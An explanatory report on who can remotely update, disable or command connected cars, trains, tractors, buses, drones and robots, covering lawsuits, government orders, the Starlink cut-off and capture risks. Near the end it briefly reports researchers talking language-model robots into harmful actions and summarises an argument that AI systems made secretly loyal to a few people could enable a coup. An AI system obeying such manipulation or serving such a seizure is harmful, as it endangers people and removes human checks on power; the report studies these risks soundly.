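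Owners have also tried older claims, such as trespass to chattels, which means intentional interference with someone else's belongings. In 2003 California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had e-mailed thousands of its staff, because the messages had neither damaged the computers nor impaired how they worked. By that test, an owner has a better case against an update that shortens a car's range than against one that makes it drive more aggressively. Owners may also have a claim under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers knowingly sending code that damages a computer without authorisation, but they normally need losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Consent is a strong defence to both claims, since the owner either accepted the update or signed the terms.

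American courts have given few clear answers. Printer owners sued HP after its software began rejecting other companies' ink cartridges in 2016, and iPhone owners sued Apple over updates that slowed phones with worn batteries. Both suits included claims of trespass and unauthorised access. Neither company got its case dismissed entirely, and both settled, HP for $1.5 million and Apple for up to $500 million.

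After several battery fires, Tesla sent an update in May 2019 that temporarily reduced the maximum charge of 1,743 Model S cars. Tesla had a safety reason, but owners lost range they had paid for. Tesla also settled, agreeing in 2021 to pay them $625 each. Most buyers would struggle to bring such a case now, because Tesla's standard order agreement sends disputes to private arbitration unless the buyer opts out within 30 days.

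German courts have dealt with owners who refused an update outright. After Volkswagen admitted cheating on diesel emissions tests, the authorities required owners to have new software installed at a workshop. Some refused because they feared for their engines or wanted to preserve evidence for their own lawsuits. Local officials banned their cars from the road, and in August 2018 appeal judges in Münster upheld such bans. Four years later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Austrian cases that software from Volkswagen's update, which reduced emissions control outside a range of 15 to 33°C, was generally unlawful too. The owners who refused had a stronger argument than the German judges recognized, but they couldn't drive the banned cars in the meantime.

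### The trains that would not start

A Polish railway had a dispute over software in its trains, though nobody had sent that software by radio. The manufacturer Newag delivered eleven Impuls passenger trains to the regional railway Koleje Dolnośląskie in 2017. Four years later the railway hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul them, after Newag had also bid for the work. After the overhaul, the trains would not start.

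SPS brought in engineers from Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who found instructions in the software that locked the trains under certain conditions. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* describes the first version as a timer that locked a train after ten days without moving. Two trains locked while waiting to go to SPS, so the workshop couldn't have broken them. Newag got them running again, and the engineers later found that someone had lengthened the timer to 21 days. Software on other trains compared their GPS position with the locations of independent workshops.

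According to Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, one train locked itself on 21 November and 21 December each year and unlocked itself on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021.

The engineers unlocked most of the trains by changing stored settings. They didn't change the program, because a modified program would have needed new certification before the trains could carry passengers. As a result, they couldn't unlock the train with the calendar lock. Another railway disconnected the GPS receiver.

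Railway Technology reported that the engineers also say the trains' software can't be updated remotely. Whoever installed the locks therefore needed access to the trains, and the locks then worked without further commands. Refusing every remote update would not have protected an owner against them.

Newag denies adding anything to disable its trains or keep competitors from servicing them. In its position paper, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), the company argues that it has no motive, since maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector told iFixit that Newag had charged around €25,000 per unlock. iFixit campaigns for repair rights and openly sides with the engineers, but deputy digital minister Olszewski (2025) wrote to parliament that Poland's national cyber response team also judged the engineers' reports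 credible.

Newag has also suggested that competitors tampered with the software. Its own lawsuit undermines that theory, because Newag told the court that the engineers had installed no modified software, which means they can't have installed the locks. Newag apparently made this claim because EU judges ruled in 2021 that a lawful buyer may decompile a program (translate it back into readable code) to correct errors. Newag argues that this right doesn't protect the engineers if they corrected nothing. It is still unclear from this who installed the locks, and the deputy justice minister, Myrcha (2025), called finding the people responsible one of the main aims of the criminal investigation.

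Newag's best legal point is that Koleje Dolnośląskie bought the trains but never obtained the control software or a licence for it. Newag says the rail regulator had repeatedly told railways to settle such rights in their contracts. EU rules give independent garages access to carmakers' repair information, but Newag says railways have no equivalent right. Although the railway owned eleven trains, it had to ask Newag for an offer to get one of them started.

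Newag is suing SPS and three of the engineers in courts in Warsaw and Gdańsk, alleging copyright infringement, unfair competition and damage to its reputation. It seeks more than $3 million in total. The Warsaw case opened in August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to close it to the public. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim. Poland has since adopted a law that allows early dismissal of suits meant to silence critics (International Press Institute, *Poland*, 2026), but it isn't clear whether the law will help defendants who are already in court.

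Public authorities have moved slowly:

- The competition office opened an inquiry in December 2023 and sent out more than 50 requests for information, according to Grabiec (2024), who then headed the prime minister's office. The inquiry did not name Newag or anyone else as a party.
- The rail regulator found no legal ground to take the trains out of service. The stoppages reported to it had all happened during maintenance, whereas iFixit describes passengers stranded near one workshop.
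- Prosecutors in Kraków are investigating whether someone misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them losses, according to Prokuratura Krajowa, the national prosecutor's office. In February 2025 they were still planning to get an expert opinion, more than two years after the response team had taken the engineers' findings to anti-corruption officers.

### John Deere's repair software

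Deere's control over repairs was much more open. Modern tractors need software to diagnose many faults and to make some replacement parts work, and Deere gave the full version only to its authorised dealers. A farmer with a broken combine at harvest time had to wait for one of them. (Dealers can also disable some machines remotely, as happened with tractors stolen during the war in Ukraine.)

Farmers were the first to sue John Deere over the right to repair. Judges combined 18 lawsuits in 2022, according to AgNavigator's *John Deere to pay $99m in right-to-repair settlement, amid ongoing FTC litigation* (2026). Deere agreed to pay $99 million and supply digital repair tools for ten years, without any finding of wrongdoing. Farm Policy News noted that the deal needed a judge's approval.

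The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, had brought its own case in January 2025, and five states joined it. They accused Deere of illegally forcing farmers to use its dealers. Deere settled on 8 July 2026. For ten years, with the FTC and the states supervising, it must give farmers and independent mechanics the same repair resources that its dealers get, including the software. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the required terms as "fair and reasonable", so the price could still be disputed.

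404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* judged Deere's settlement with the FTC and states far better than the farmers' own, but that settlement still has gaps. Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026) reports that farmers get a new repair resource only once more than half of the authorised dealers have it. Deere could presumably keep a tool from farmers by giving it to half of the dealers or fewer. Lipton's *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (2026) reports that advocates welcomed the deal with reservations, and that some asked why the government hadn't gone to trial. A trial might have produced a ruling that other manufacturers had to heed. The settlement binds only Deere, and it will expire while many of Deere's tractors are still in use.

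The settlement is also about repair. It greatly helps a farmer whose tractor has broken down, but does much less for one who dislikes how an update has changed a working tractor.

### A maker that acts and a maker that vanishes

In November 2019 a dealer bought a used Model S from Tesla at auction. The car came with two driver-assistance packages, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, then worth $8,000 together. A few days later, Tesla checked its records and decided that nobody had paid for them. The dealer had already advertised the car with both packages and sold it that way in December. Tesla then removed them remotely and told the new owner that he hadn't paid for them. It restored them after the car website Jalopnik published the story in February 2020, and blamed a miscommunication.

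The buyer had no chance to refuse, because Tesla treated the change as a correction to its records. A used-car buyer normally relies on what the car can do on the day of the sale, but a tethered car's features also depend on the maker's database. Publicity got this owner his features back, but it would help less once hundreds of owners had made the same complaint.

A manufacturer's bankruptcy can leave owners without software support, even if nobody sends a harmful command. Fisker, an American company, built about 11,000 electric Ocean SUVs and filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, when the cars still had software faults and open recalls. Owners faced losing the servers behind the phone app and the engineers who wrote the software fixes. Fisker at first wanted owners to pay the labour costs of recalls, but dropped the idea after the federal government objected.

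American bankruptcy law lets a licensee go on using software after the company that licensed it fails, but doesn't make the failed company maintain it. Thousands of Fisker owners formed an association to find parts and keep the software working. The best-placed customer was American Lease, a New York company that rents cars to taxi drivers. It had agreed to buy about 3,300 unsold Oceans for up to $46.25 million, then learned that Fisker couldn't move the cars' data to a server outside its control. American Lease negotiated access to the source code and cloud services for $2.5 million over five years. That was more than a single household could afford, but spread across the fleet it came to about $150 per car per year.

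The two risks call for different protection. An owner who fears interference may want to cut the data connection, but would lose the remote repairs that a maker still in business can provide. A buyer worried about the maker going bankrupt can ask for escrow, in which an independent party holds the source code and signing keys and releases them if the maker fails. That party would have to guard the keys as securely as the maker does.

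### Who can afford to say no?

An owner who refuses an update keeps only their own car on the old software. If 5% of the owners in a fleet of two million decline a harmful update, the other 1.9 million cars still get it. Owners who wait may also learn from problems in other people's cars. A Jeep owner who waited two days in October 2025 would have missed the update that cut power to moving cars. But waiting only works this way if most owners don't wait. Owners also can't refuse a remote command, which arrives without a request for permission.

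Some refusals endanger other people. When Tesla removed the rolling stop in 2022, the drivers most likely to decline the update were presumably those who liked the feature, which often put pedestrians and cyclists at risk. A robot with an unrepaired security hole endangers its owner's visitors, and also strangers if an attacker can use it to reach other machines. Owners should therefore have more freedom to refuse a new feature than a safety repair. Even if manufacturers sent the two separately, they would have an incentive to label an unpopular feature as a repair.

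Unlike a household, a large buyer can settle these matters before paying. Suppose a lawyer charges $50,000 to negotiate a contract that lets the buyer test each update, postpone it and keep the old version. That comes to about $15 per car for a fleet of 3,300, but it could exceed the price of a single car. The maker also has little reason to negotiate with a household, because it would lose only one sale if the household refused to buy.

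An owner has the most leverage before signing the contract, as Koleje Dolnośląskie learned only after signing. Large buyers also bargain in their own interest. A taxi company might ask for a higher speed margin, or for a veto over updates that would keep its cars off profitable roads. A rental company might want the power to disable a car when a driver falls behind on payments. Some American car lenders can already do this with devices that stop the engine from starting. In 2014 a Nevada woman told the New York Times that such a device had kept her from driving her feverish daughter to hospital.

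## When do governments command or cut off a fleet?

A lender can disable a car because the borrower agreed to it in the loan, but governments sometimes want similar powers over machines whose users haven't agreed. Police may want to listen inside a suspect's car, a fire chief may want every robotaxi off a street, and an army may want to stop its enemy's equipment. Governments seldom hold the signing keys to a commercial fleet, so they usually have to order or persuade the company that does, or keep its machines out of the country.

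### The FBI and the emergency button

Some luxury cars around 2001 had an assistance system with an emergency button. If a car was stolen, the company that ran the system could open a phone line to it and listen to the people inside. According to The Register's *Court limits in-car FBI spying* (2003), FBI agents in Las Vegas obtained a series of 30-day court orders that required the company to open the line in a suspect's car and pass the call to them. The company obeyed the first order but not the next. When a judge insisted, it complied and then appealed.

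The appeal succeeded because the driver couldn't use any of the system's other services while FBI agents listened. If the driver pressed the emergency button or a crash set off the airbags, the system only sent a tone down the open line. The FBI might be the only listener, and its agents had to stop listening when the conversation turned to matters unrelated to the investigation.

*In the Matter of the Application of the United States* (Berzon, 2003) is a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. All three judges agreed that wiretap law lets a judge order an in-car service company to help agents listen in, because it serves the suspect and is uniquely able to assist. But the law also requires "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service, and two of the judges held that shutting the service down completely was too much. Berzon wrote that someone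 who asks a carpenter for a repair "with a minimum of expense" hasn't authorised a million-dollar job, even if no cheaper repair is possible. Judge Richard Tallman dissented. He read "minimum" as the least interference that would still let the agents listen, and noted that there was no evidence that anyone in the car had tried to use the service.

The facts of this case are proved, and the FBI was in effect borrowing the company's power to send commands to its cars, one car at a time. The ruling settles that a court can order a company to use a remote function it already has, at least for eavesdropping. It protects today's drivers less than the FBI's defeat suggests, because the company won only on the ground that its system couldn't stream sound to agents and make an emergency call at the same time. Berzon acknowledged that the company might be able to redesign the system so that agents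 could listen without disabling anything, though wiretap law didn't require it to. The maker of a car that can already do both couldn't raise the same objection.

### Could a court compel an update?

In 2016 the FBI asked Apple to help it unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI didn't have the passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge, ordered Apple to remove the auto-erase function and the limit on guesses. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the order indicated that Apple might have to write custom software to do so. The FBI couldn't install its own version, because an iPhone accepts system software only if Apple has signed it.

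The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal judges issue orders they need to make their other decisions effective. The Supreme Court held in 1977 that such orders can require a telephone company to help investigators but can't impose an unreasonable burden. Apple argued that the act gave no basis to "conscript Apple to create software", as the privacy group EPIC quotes it, and that forcing it to write code would violate its freedom of speech. The government replied that the software would work on only one phone. Apple's lawyers said this was "not a case about one isolated iPhone", according to Good Morning America's *Apple Files to Vacate Court Order in San Bernardino iPhone Case* (2016). They expected many more requests once the software existed.

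No judge ruled on those arguments. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it dropped its demand for the company's help, saying it had got into the phone with outside help. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request in February, but his decision doesn't bind other judges. It is still unsettled whether an American court can make a company write and sign an update.

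The two disputes suggest how a judge might treat a request involving a car. Suppose police have a warrant for a suspect and want the manufacturer to unlock the car's doors. If the manufacturer already has a command to unlock them, the request resembles the one in Las Vegas, although police would need a legal basis other than wiretap law. If the manufacturer would have to write special software, the request resembles the one to Apple. The government could again promise that the software would affect only one machine. That would be technically feasible for a car that follows the Uptane standard, because the director server already prepares separate instructions for each car. But by complying, the company would show that it can do such work, which would make it harder to argue that the next request is unreasonable.

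In both disputes, the company had done nothing wrong. EchoStar, by contrast, had infringed a patent before a judge told it to disable recording on its customers' machines. Judges have much more freedom to give orders to a company that has lost a case, so a government that wants to change a whole fleet may do better to sue the manufacturer than to ask for its help.

### Two minutes to clear the area

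When San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, the city had no formal way to order Waymo to move its stalled cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive instead, which worked only because he had the number and the executive was reading his messages. At 5:46 pm he wrote that a car was keeping a fire engine from a fire on Grant Avenue, and he kept sending locations for the next three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

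California had already passed a law to deal with such situations, but it didn't take effect until 1 July 2026. Under Assembly Bill 1777, whose text Autoblog.gr (2026) reproduces, an emergency official can send the company a geofencing message, which marks out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its driverless cars to leave or avoid the area. It must also keep a telephone line open for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice link to a remote human operator.

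California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the company must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars ignore a closed area, and it used the same power in November to take Waymo off the freeways. According to the DMV's explanation of the final rules, the official who sends the closure message sets the closure's length and can extend it.

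The official has no direct connection to the cars and can stop them only in one place, by sending a message to Waymo. If Waymo's servers failed or its staff refused, the message would have no effect, and the DMV could only punish the company later.

How much of a fleet the power affects depends on the size of the area. If 1,000 robotaxis were spread evenly over San Francisco's 47 square miles, an area with a quarter-mile radius, enough for a large fire, would contain about four of them. If the area covered the whole city, the message would amount to an order to close the service. The DMV's announcement mentions no maximum size. A fire chief is unlikely to misuse the power, but a city government in a dispute with Waymo might be tempted to, and a judge would then have to decide what counts as an emergency.

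Officials don't seem to have used the power much, if at all. In late July, Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* reported that nobody had yet sent a geofencing message, but the article is unsigned and gives no source. "Kill switch" is also the wrong term, because the law requires cars to leave the area and a car that stopped inside it would be in violation.

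On 4 July, three days after the law took effect, more than 100,000 people packed San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, according to Entrepreneur. About a dozen Waymos got stuck in the traffic for hours, and some ran out of battery. A geofencing message wouldn't have freed them, because Waymo could have told the cars to leave within two minutes, but they would have had nowhere to go. The message could have helped if sent in the afternoon, before the streets filled.

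Another state law will let cities fine a company up to $10,000 from 2028 if its car obstructs emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin has proposed national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency work, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). His bill, too, will lapse if it doesn't pass before 3 January.

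### Two buses inside a mountain

California can give Waymo orders because Waymo needs the state's permits and has its offices there. A government has less influence over a manufacturer whose engineers and keys are in another country, and it may fear that the manufacturer would have to obey another government.

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested that fear in 2025. It took two electric buses, a new Yutong from China and a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands, into a mountain where rock blocked outside signals. An Associated Press photograph in Newsday dates a test of the Yutong to 14 August, and Ruter published the results in late October. Its engineers examined whether someone could watch passengers through the cameras or interfere with the bus remotely.

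Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus's control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The Yutong bus could also receive remote updates, while the VDL bus could not. The cameras on the buses were not connected to the internet, so nobody could use them to spy on passengers from outside. Experts also found security holes in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's owner has since fixed them.

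Yutong's access to the buses is well documented, but its ability to stop one is inferred from that access. Ruter does not describe stopping a bus remotely itself. It did not report that Yutong had ever stopped one, tried to stop one or sent a harmful update, and nobody has produced evidence of misuse. Some news reports made a stronger claim than Ruter did, including an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025), which says the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off".

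Yutong disputes the inference and called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. It also said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control, and that it keeps European data on servers in Frankfurt. This reply is hard to reconcile with a connection to the battery and power controls. The conflict may arise because Yutong was describing how it uses the connection, while Ruter was describing what the connection would allow. With Yutong's cooperation, an independent engineer could settle the matter by trying to stop a bus through the company's update system.

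Ruter's test provides little evidence about whether Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because it compared a new connected bus with an older one that lacked remote updates. A new European bus with remote updates could give its manufacturer the same access. The difference would be which government could put pressure on the manufacturer, which the test can't measure.

Ruter did something unusual for an owner and gave itself the technical power to block outside signals to its buses. The Yutong bus has only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter could easily isolate it. Ruter is also adding a delay to incoming signals so that its staff can inspect updates before the bus receives them. These measures are easy while buses have few connected systems, but Ruter warned that the next generation, with more driver assistance and automation, will be harder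 to separate from its manufacturer. It plans to put stricter security requirements in future contracts.

### Keeping foreign machines out

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to block most connected vehicles with ties to China or Russia before they are sold in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles*, from the office that enforces the rule, explains that the Chinese and Russian governments may compel companies to share data or allow remote access to cars in the United States. Automotive Dive quotes the bureau's warning that foreign adversaries could "remotely manipulate vehicles". The bureau didn't need to show that anyone had done so.

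The rule covers the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, and the software that drives it. It took legal effect on 17 March 2025, but its bans start later. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives these dates:

- From model year 2027, importers and manufacturers can't use covered software from companies with close enough ties to China or Russia.
- From the same model year, manufacturers with such ties can't sell new connected cars in the United States, even cars they build there.
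- From model year 2030, the ban extends to connection hardware. For parts without a model year, it starts on 1 January 2029.

Importers and manufacturers must also certify each year that they comply, and the department can authorise exceptions. Many 2027 models are already on sale, so the software ban has begun to take effect.

Under one exemption to the rule, new cars can still use software that a Chinese company supplied before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese control changes it after that date. Officials evidently worry less about old Chinese code, which engineers can inspect, than about a Chinese company being able to keep changing it.

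The rule applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds, about 4.5 tonnes. Electric city buses weigh far more, so the rule wouldn't have kept out the Yutong bus that Ruter tested. The department intended to write a separate rule for commercial vehicles, according to JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*.

Drones and robots come under the FCC's Covered List instead. The list has included foreign-made drones since December 2025 and foreign-made robots since July 2026. Both listings cover equipment from any foreign country, though China makes most of it, and keep new models off the American market.

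The two agencies have treated updates in nearly opposite ways. Commerce allows some old Chinese software in new cars but no further Chinese changes to it. The FCC keeps out new foreign models, but its waivers let foreign manufacturers continue updating old ones. The difference makes sense because very few Americans own Chinese cars and many own DJI drones, and cutting off the drones' updates would leave security holes for others to exploit. But it means that a manufacturer the FCC considers a national security risk keeps the technical ability to change the drones and robots Americans already have. The FCC doesn't inspect each update to see whether it qualifies for a waiver.

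China has restricted foreign cars, mainly because of their cameras. In March 2021 its military barred Teslas from its compounds. Elon Musk responded that Tesla would be shut down if it used its cars to spy in China or anywhere else. In the summer of 2022 police kept Teslas out of Beidaihe, the seaside resort where Communist Party leaders hold a yearly retreat. Chinese authorities published few of these orders, so most of the evidence comes from drivers and local officials who spoke to reporters.

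Tesla has stored its Chinese cars' data in China since 2021. In April 2024 a Chinese industry association listed Tesla's Shanghai-built models among those that met the country's data rules, and Tesla said that local authorities had lifted their restrictions on where its cars could go. Guards can enforce such restrictions without the manufacturer's help by turning cars away at the gate, but this doesn't prevent a remote command from reaching cars elsewhere in the country.

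### The stolen harvesters

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership called Agrotek. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that the troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. Satellite tracking showed that some of them traveled more than 700 miles to the village of Zakhan Yurt in Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters there, they found that someone had locked them remotely.

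The account of the remote lock relies largely on one contact in Melitopol, whom CNN didn't name for safety reasons. CNN had footage of a truck with a military marking taking some of the equipment away, but the contact is the only person it quotes about the lock, so the claim is credible but unproved.

It's also unclear who sent the command. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the dealership, while The Drive notes that the reports don't identify the sender. If it was Agrotek, the owner was stopping its own stolen property, which few people would object to. If it was Deere, a manufacturer in Illinois was using its power to stop machines in a war zone, presumably with the dealer's approval. Neither company would have needed a government order, and the Ukrainian police could have done little to help in an occupied city.

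Locking the machines didn't get them back. CNN's contact had heard that the thieves were consulting people in Russia about how to bypass the lock, and said they could still sell the harvesters for parts. Remote disablement is least effective against someone who has physical possession of the machine and plenty of time to work on it.

The remote locking of 27 stolen harvesters in Chechnya is a popular case because the victims were sympathetic and the targets were thieves. The company could probably use the same command to lock harvesters that farmers in Iowa have paid for, even at harvest time. The law and the company's own interest prevent that.

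### An order to an engineer

The most serious account of a private company cutting off access in wartime concerns Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine's army uses Starlink to fly drones and aim artillery, so losing the connection can make those machines unusable even if no one sends them a command.

In a July 2025 Reuters investigation, reprinted by Insurance Journal, three people familiar with the order said that Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022. Nicolls told colleagues, "We have to do this," according to one of the three, and staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that surveillance drones went dark and that troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine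 later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any error. Musk and Nicolls did not respond to Reuters. A few months earlier, Musk had written about cutting off Ukraine, "we would never do such a thing".

The evidence for the outage is much firmer than the evidence that Musk ordered it. Two named sources, a Ukrainian signals specialist and a drone expert, described losing the connection, one for several hours and the other for several days. The claim that Musk gave the order comes from the three unnamed people, and SpaceX disputes it. Reuters couldn't establish exactly when he gave the alleged order, how long the outage lasted or how far it extended. The three believed he feared that Russia would answer Ukraine's advance with nuclear weapons. Some senior American officials shared that fear, so the decision, if he made it, wasn't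 necessarily foolish. But it would have been a decision about the course of a war, and Ukrainian officials who phoned the Pentagon in a panic got few explanations.

People often confuse this with another episode. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage turned off near Crimea that same September to prevent an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Starlink had never worked there and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Refusing to extend a service can have the same effect on a drone as withdrawing it, but soldiers can plan around an area that has never had coverage.

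If the three sources are right, Musk used the power to stop, and the order needed only an executive to give it and engineers to carry it out. That makes the case relevant to cars and robots. Splitting the signing keys among five of those engineers would not have stopped the order if all five had responded as Nicolls reportedly did. If Musk gave such an order today, SpaceX's directors would have little power over him, because only he and the other holders of ten-vote shares can remove him.

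A government later gained some influence over Starlink, though not control. In 2023 the Pentagon agreed to pay for Ukraine's coverage, but it has not disclosed the contract's terms, so outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX promised not to interrupt service. Ukraine requested the next big cut-off, in early 2026. Russian troops had been getting terminals through other countries, and by the end of 2025 they had attached some to drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind the front, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

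After one such drone flew into Kyiv's government district in January, Ukrainian officials took the evidence to Musk and proposed a way to block the Russians, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site that summarised an account in The Atlantic. SpaceX then built a whitelist so that only approved terminals would work in Ukraine. On 5 February, The Washington Times (2026) reported Ukraine's claim that Russian forces had lost access. The cooperation between Ukraine and SpaceX isn't in dispute, but the claim about its effect comes from one side of the war. Ukrainian officials now help decide which terminals work, but SpaceX still runs the system that connects them.

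Musk also limits where Ukraine can use the service. He allows it throughout Ukraine, including the occupied regions, but restricts it inside Russia, according to *Moscow views SpaceX’s Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026). In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy asked President Trump to help him get permission to use it to guide strikes inside Russia, but Trump made no commitment. The American government has some influence over SpaceX, with which it had about $22 billion in contracts in 2025, but it also depends on the company. During a quarrel with Trump that year, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that takes American astronauts into orbit. He soon withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already begun to examine whether it counted as notice that SpaceX was ending the contract.

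## How could control be captured, and what would prevent it?

Capturing a fleet means gaining control of it, or of the people who are supposed to check its controller, and using that control for one's own ends. An owner or chief executive can do this with lawful authority. When Musk threatened to retire a spacecraft during a quarrel with the president, he would not have needed to break into anything to carry out the threat, because he already ran the company. A few insiders can also abuse their access, a government can take control or weaken a regulator, and an outside attacker can break in.

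### Owners, insiders and attackers

The best-known report of an owner changing software for personal reasons concerns Twitter. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk, who had bought the company less than four months earlier, was upset that President Biden's Super Bowl post had drawn more views than his own. Platformer said that about 80 engineers worked on the problem, and that the ranking software then multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk replied that the reports of boosting were false and that Twitter had fixed a bug. If Platformer's sources were right, staff took about a day to change what millions of people saw because the owner wanted it. Musk had dissolved Twitter's board, so no director could object. The Starlink order that Reuters described would be a much more serious case of the same kind.

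In early 2010, a single insider left more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, with cars that wouldn't start or horns that kept sounding. They had all bought from a dealership that fitted its cars with devices to disable them if the buyer missed payments. Police arrested a 20-year-old whom the dealership had recently laid off. Wired reported that he had used a former colleague's account and was working through a list of about 1,100 customers in alphabetical order. The dealership stopped this by resetting its passwords. It could have limited the harm by capping how many cars one account could disable in a day, since it seldom had a good reason to disable more than a few a day.

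No one has reported outside attackers capturing a large fleet of cars or humanoids, but researchers have twice shown that it might be possible. In July 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a Wired reporter drove it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days. It couldn't repair them remotely, so it mailed owners USB sticks with a software update. The mobile network Sprint also blocked the route the researchers had used, which protected cars whose owners never installed the update.

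In September 2025 other researchers published flaws in several Unitree robots, including two humanoid models. The flaws let someone nearby take full control of a robot, which could in principle then compromise others near it. The researchers said Unitree had stopped answering them before they published. Unitree later said that it had fixed most of the flaws and would send out updates. Neither episode involved a known attack on a customer. Robots that run on language models have a newer weakness. The survey by Gong and colleagues describes experiments in which researchers talked such robots, including a Unitree robot dog, into harmful actions. An attacker who does this gains control of one robot at a time, unless the same message can reach many.

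### Pressure on NHTSA

A government can weaken oversight of a fleet by cutting staff at the agency that regulates it. In early 2025, Musk was leading the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's programme for shrinking the federal workforce, while NHTSA had several open investigations of Tesla. NHTSA dismissed about 30 people that February, and the Financial Times reported that the cuts fell heavily on a small office that assesses self-driving systems.

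NHTSA replied that it would keep enforcing the law on every manufacturer, and the White House said that Musk would excuse himself if a conflict of interest arose. The pattern of dismissals could also have an innocent explanation, since the office was created only in 2023 and many of its staff were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss. No public evidence shows that Musk had a particular investigation stopped, but he had an obvious interest in a weaker agency, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether he had excused himself.

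Critics were unconvinced, and Techdirt put sarcastic quotation marks in the title of its article *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). The agency's later record is mixed. On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified them. The inquiry will examine how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some federal standards don't apply to the car, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The speed of NHTSA's response suggests that Tesla doesn't control the agency.

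NHTSA's inquiry into the Autopilot recall has been open since April 2024. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. That would help Tesla, but also every other company that wants to build cars without pedals. Outsiders who count the investigations NHTSA opens will miss any that a smaller staff never starts.

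### Would obedient machines make it easier to seize power?

The most far-reaching worry about capture comes from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their argument in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. People who seize power illegally have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers, police and officials.
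2. Those people can refuse, and attempts often fail when enough of them do.
3. Advanced AI and robots could come to do most of their work.
4. A few people could make these systems loyal to themselves, either openly or in secret.
5. A small group could then seize power without winning many people over.

Davidson and his colleagues focus mainly on armies, governments and AI companies, but their argument is in one respect stronger for civilian fleets. To block a city's bridges, a robotaxi company would need only the few people who can send fleet-wide orders, while a taxi company would have to persuade hundreds of drivers, any of whom could refuse or call the police.

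In other respects it is weaker. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose civilian control by depending on AI suppliers, uses this definition and says that AI systems can contribute to a coup but can't turn an event into one merely by coordinating. A robotaxi company that paralysed a capital would cause a crisis, but somebody would still have to take over the government.

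Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, about 3% of the number of active-duty American troops. That small share is only limited reassurance, because small forces have carried out coups. Agibot alone shipped as many robots in half a year as there are soldiers in ten or more battalions, though its robots are scattered among customers. Counterpoint counted almost four times as many shipments in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. If shipments kept quadrupling every year, which is a big assumption, manufacturers would ship about 1.4 million humanoids in the first half of 2029.

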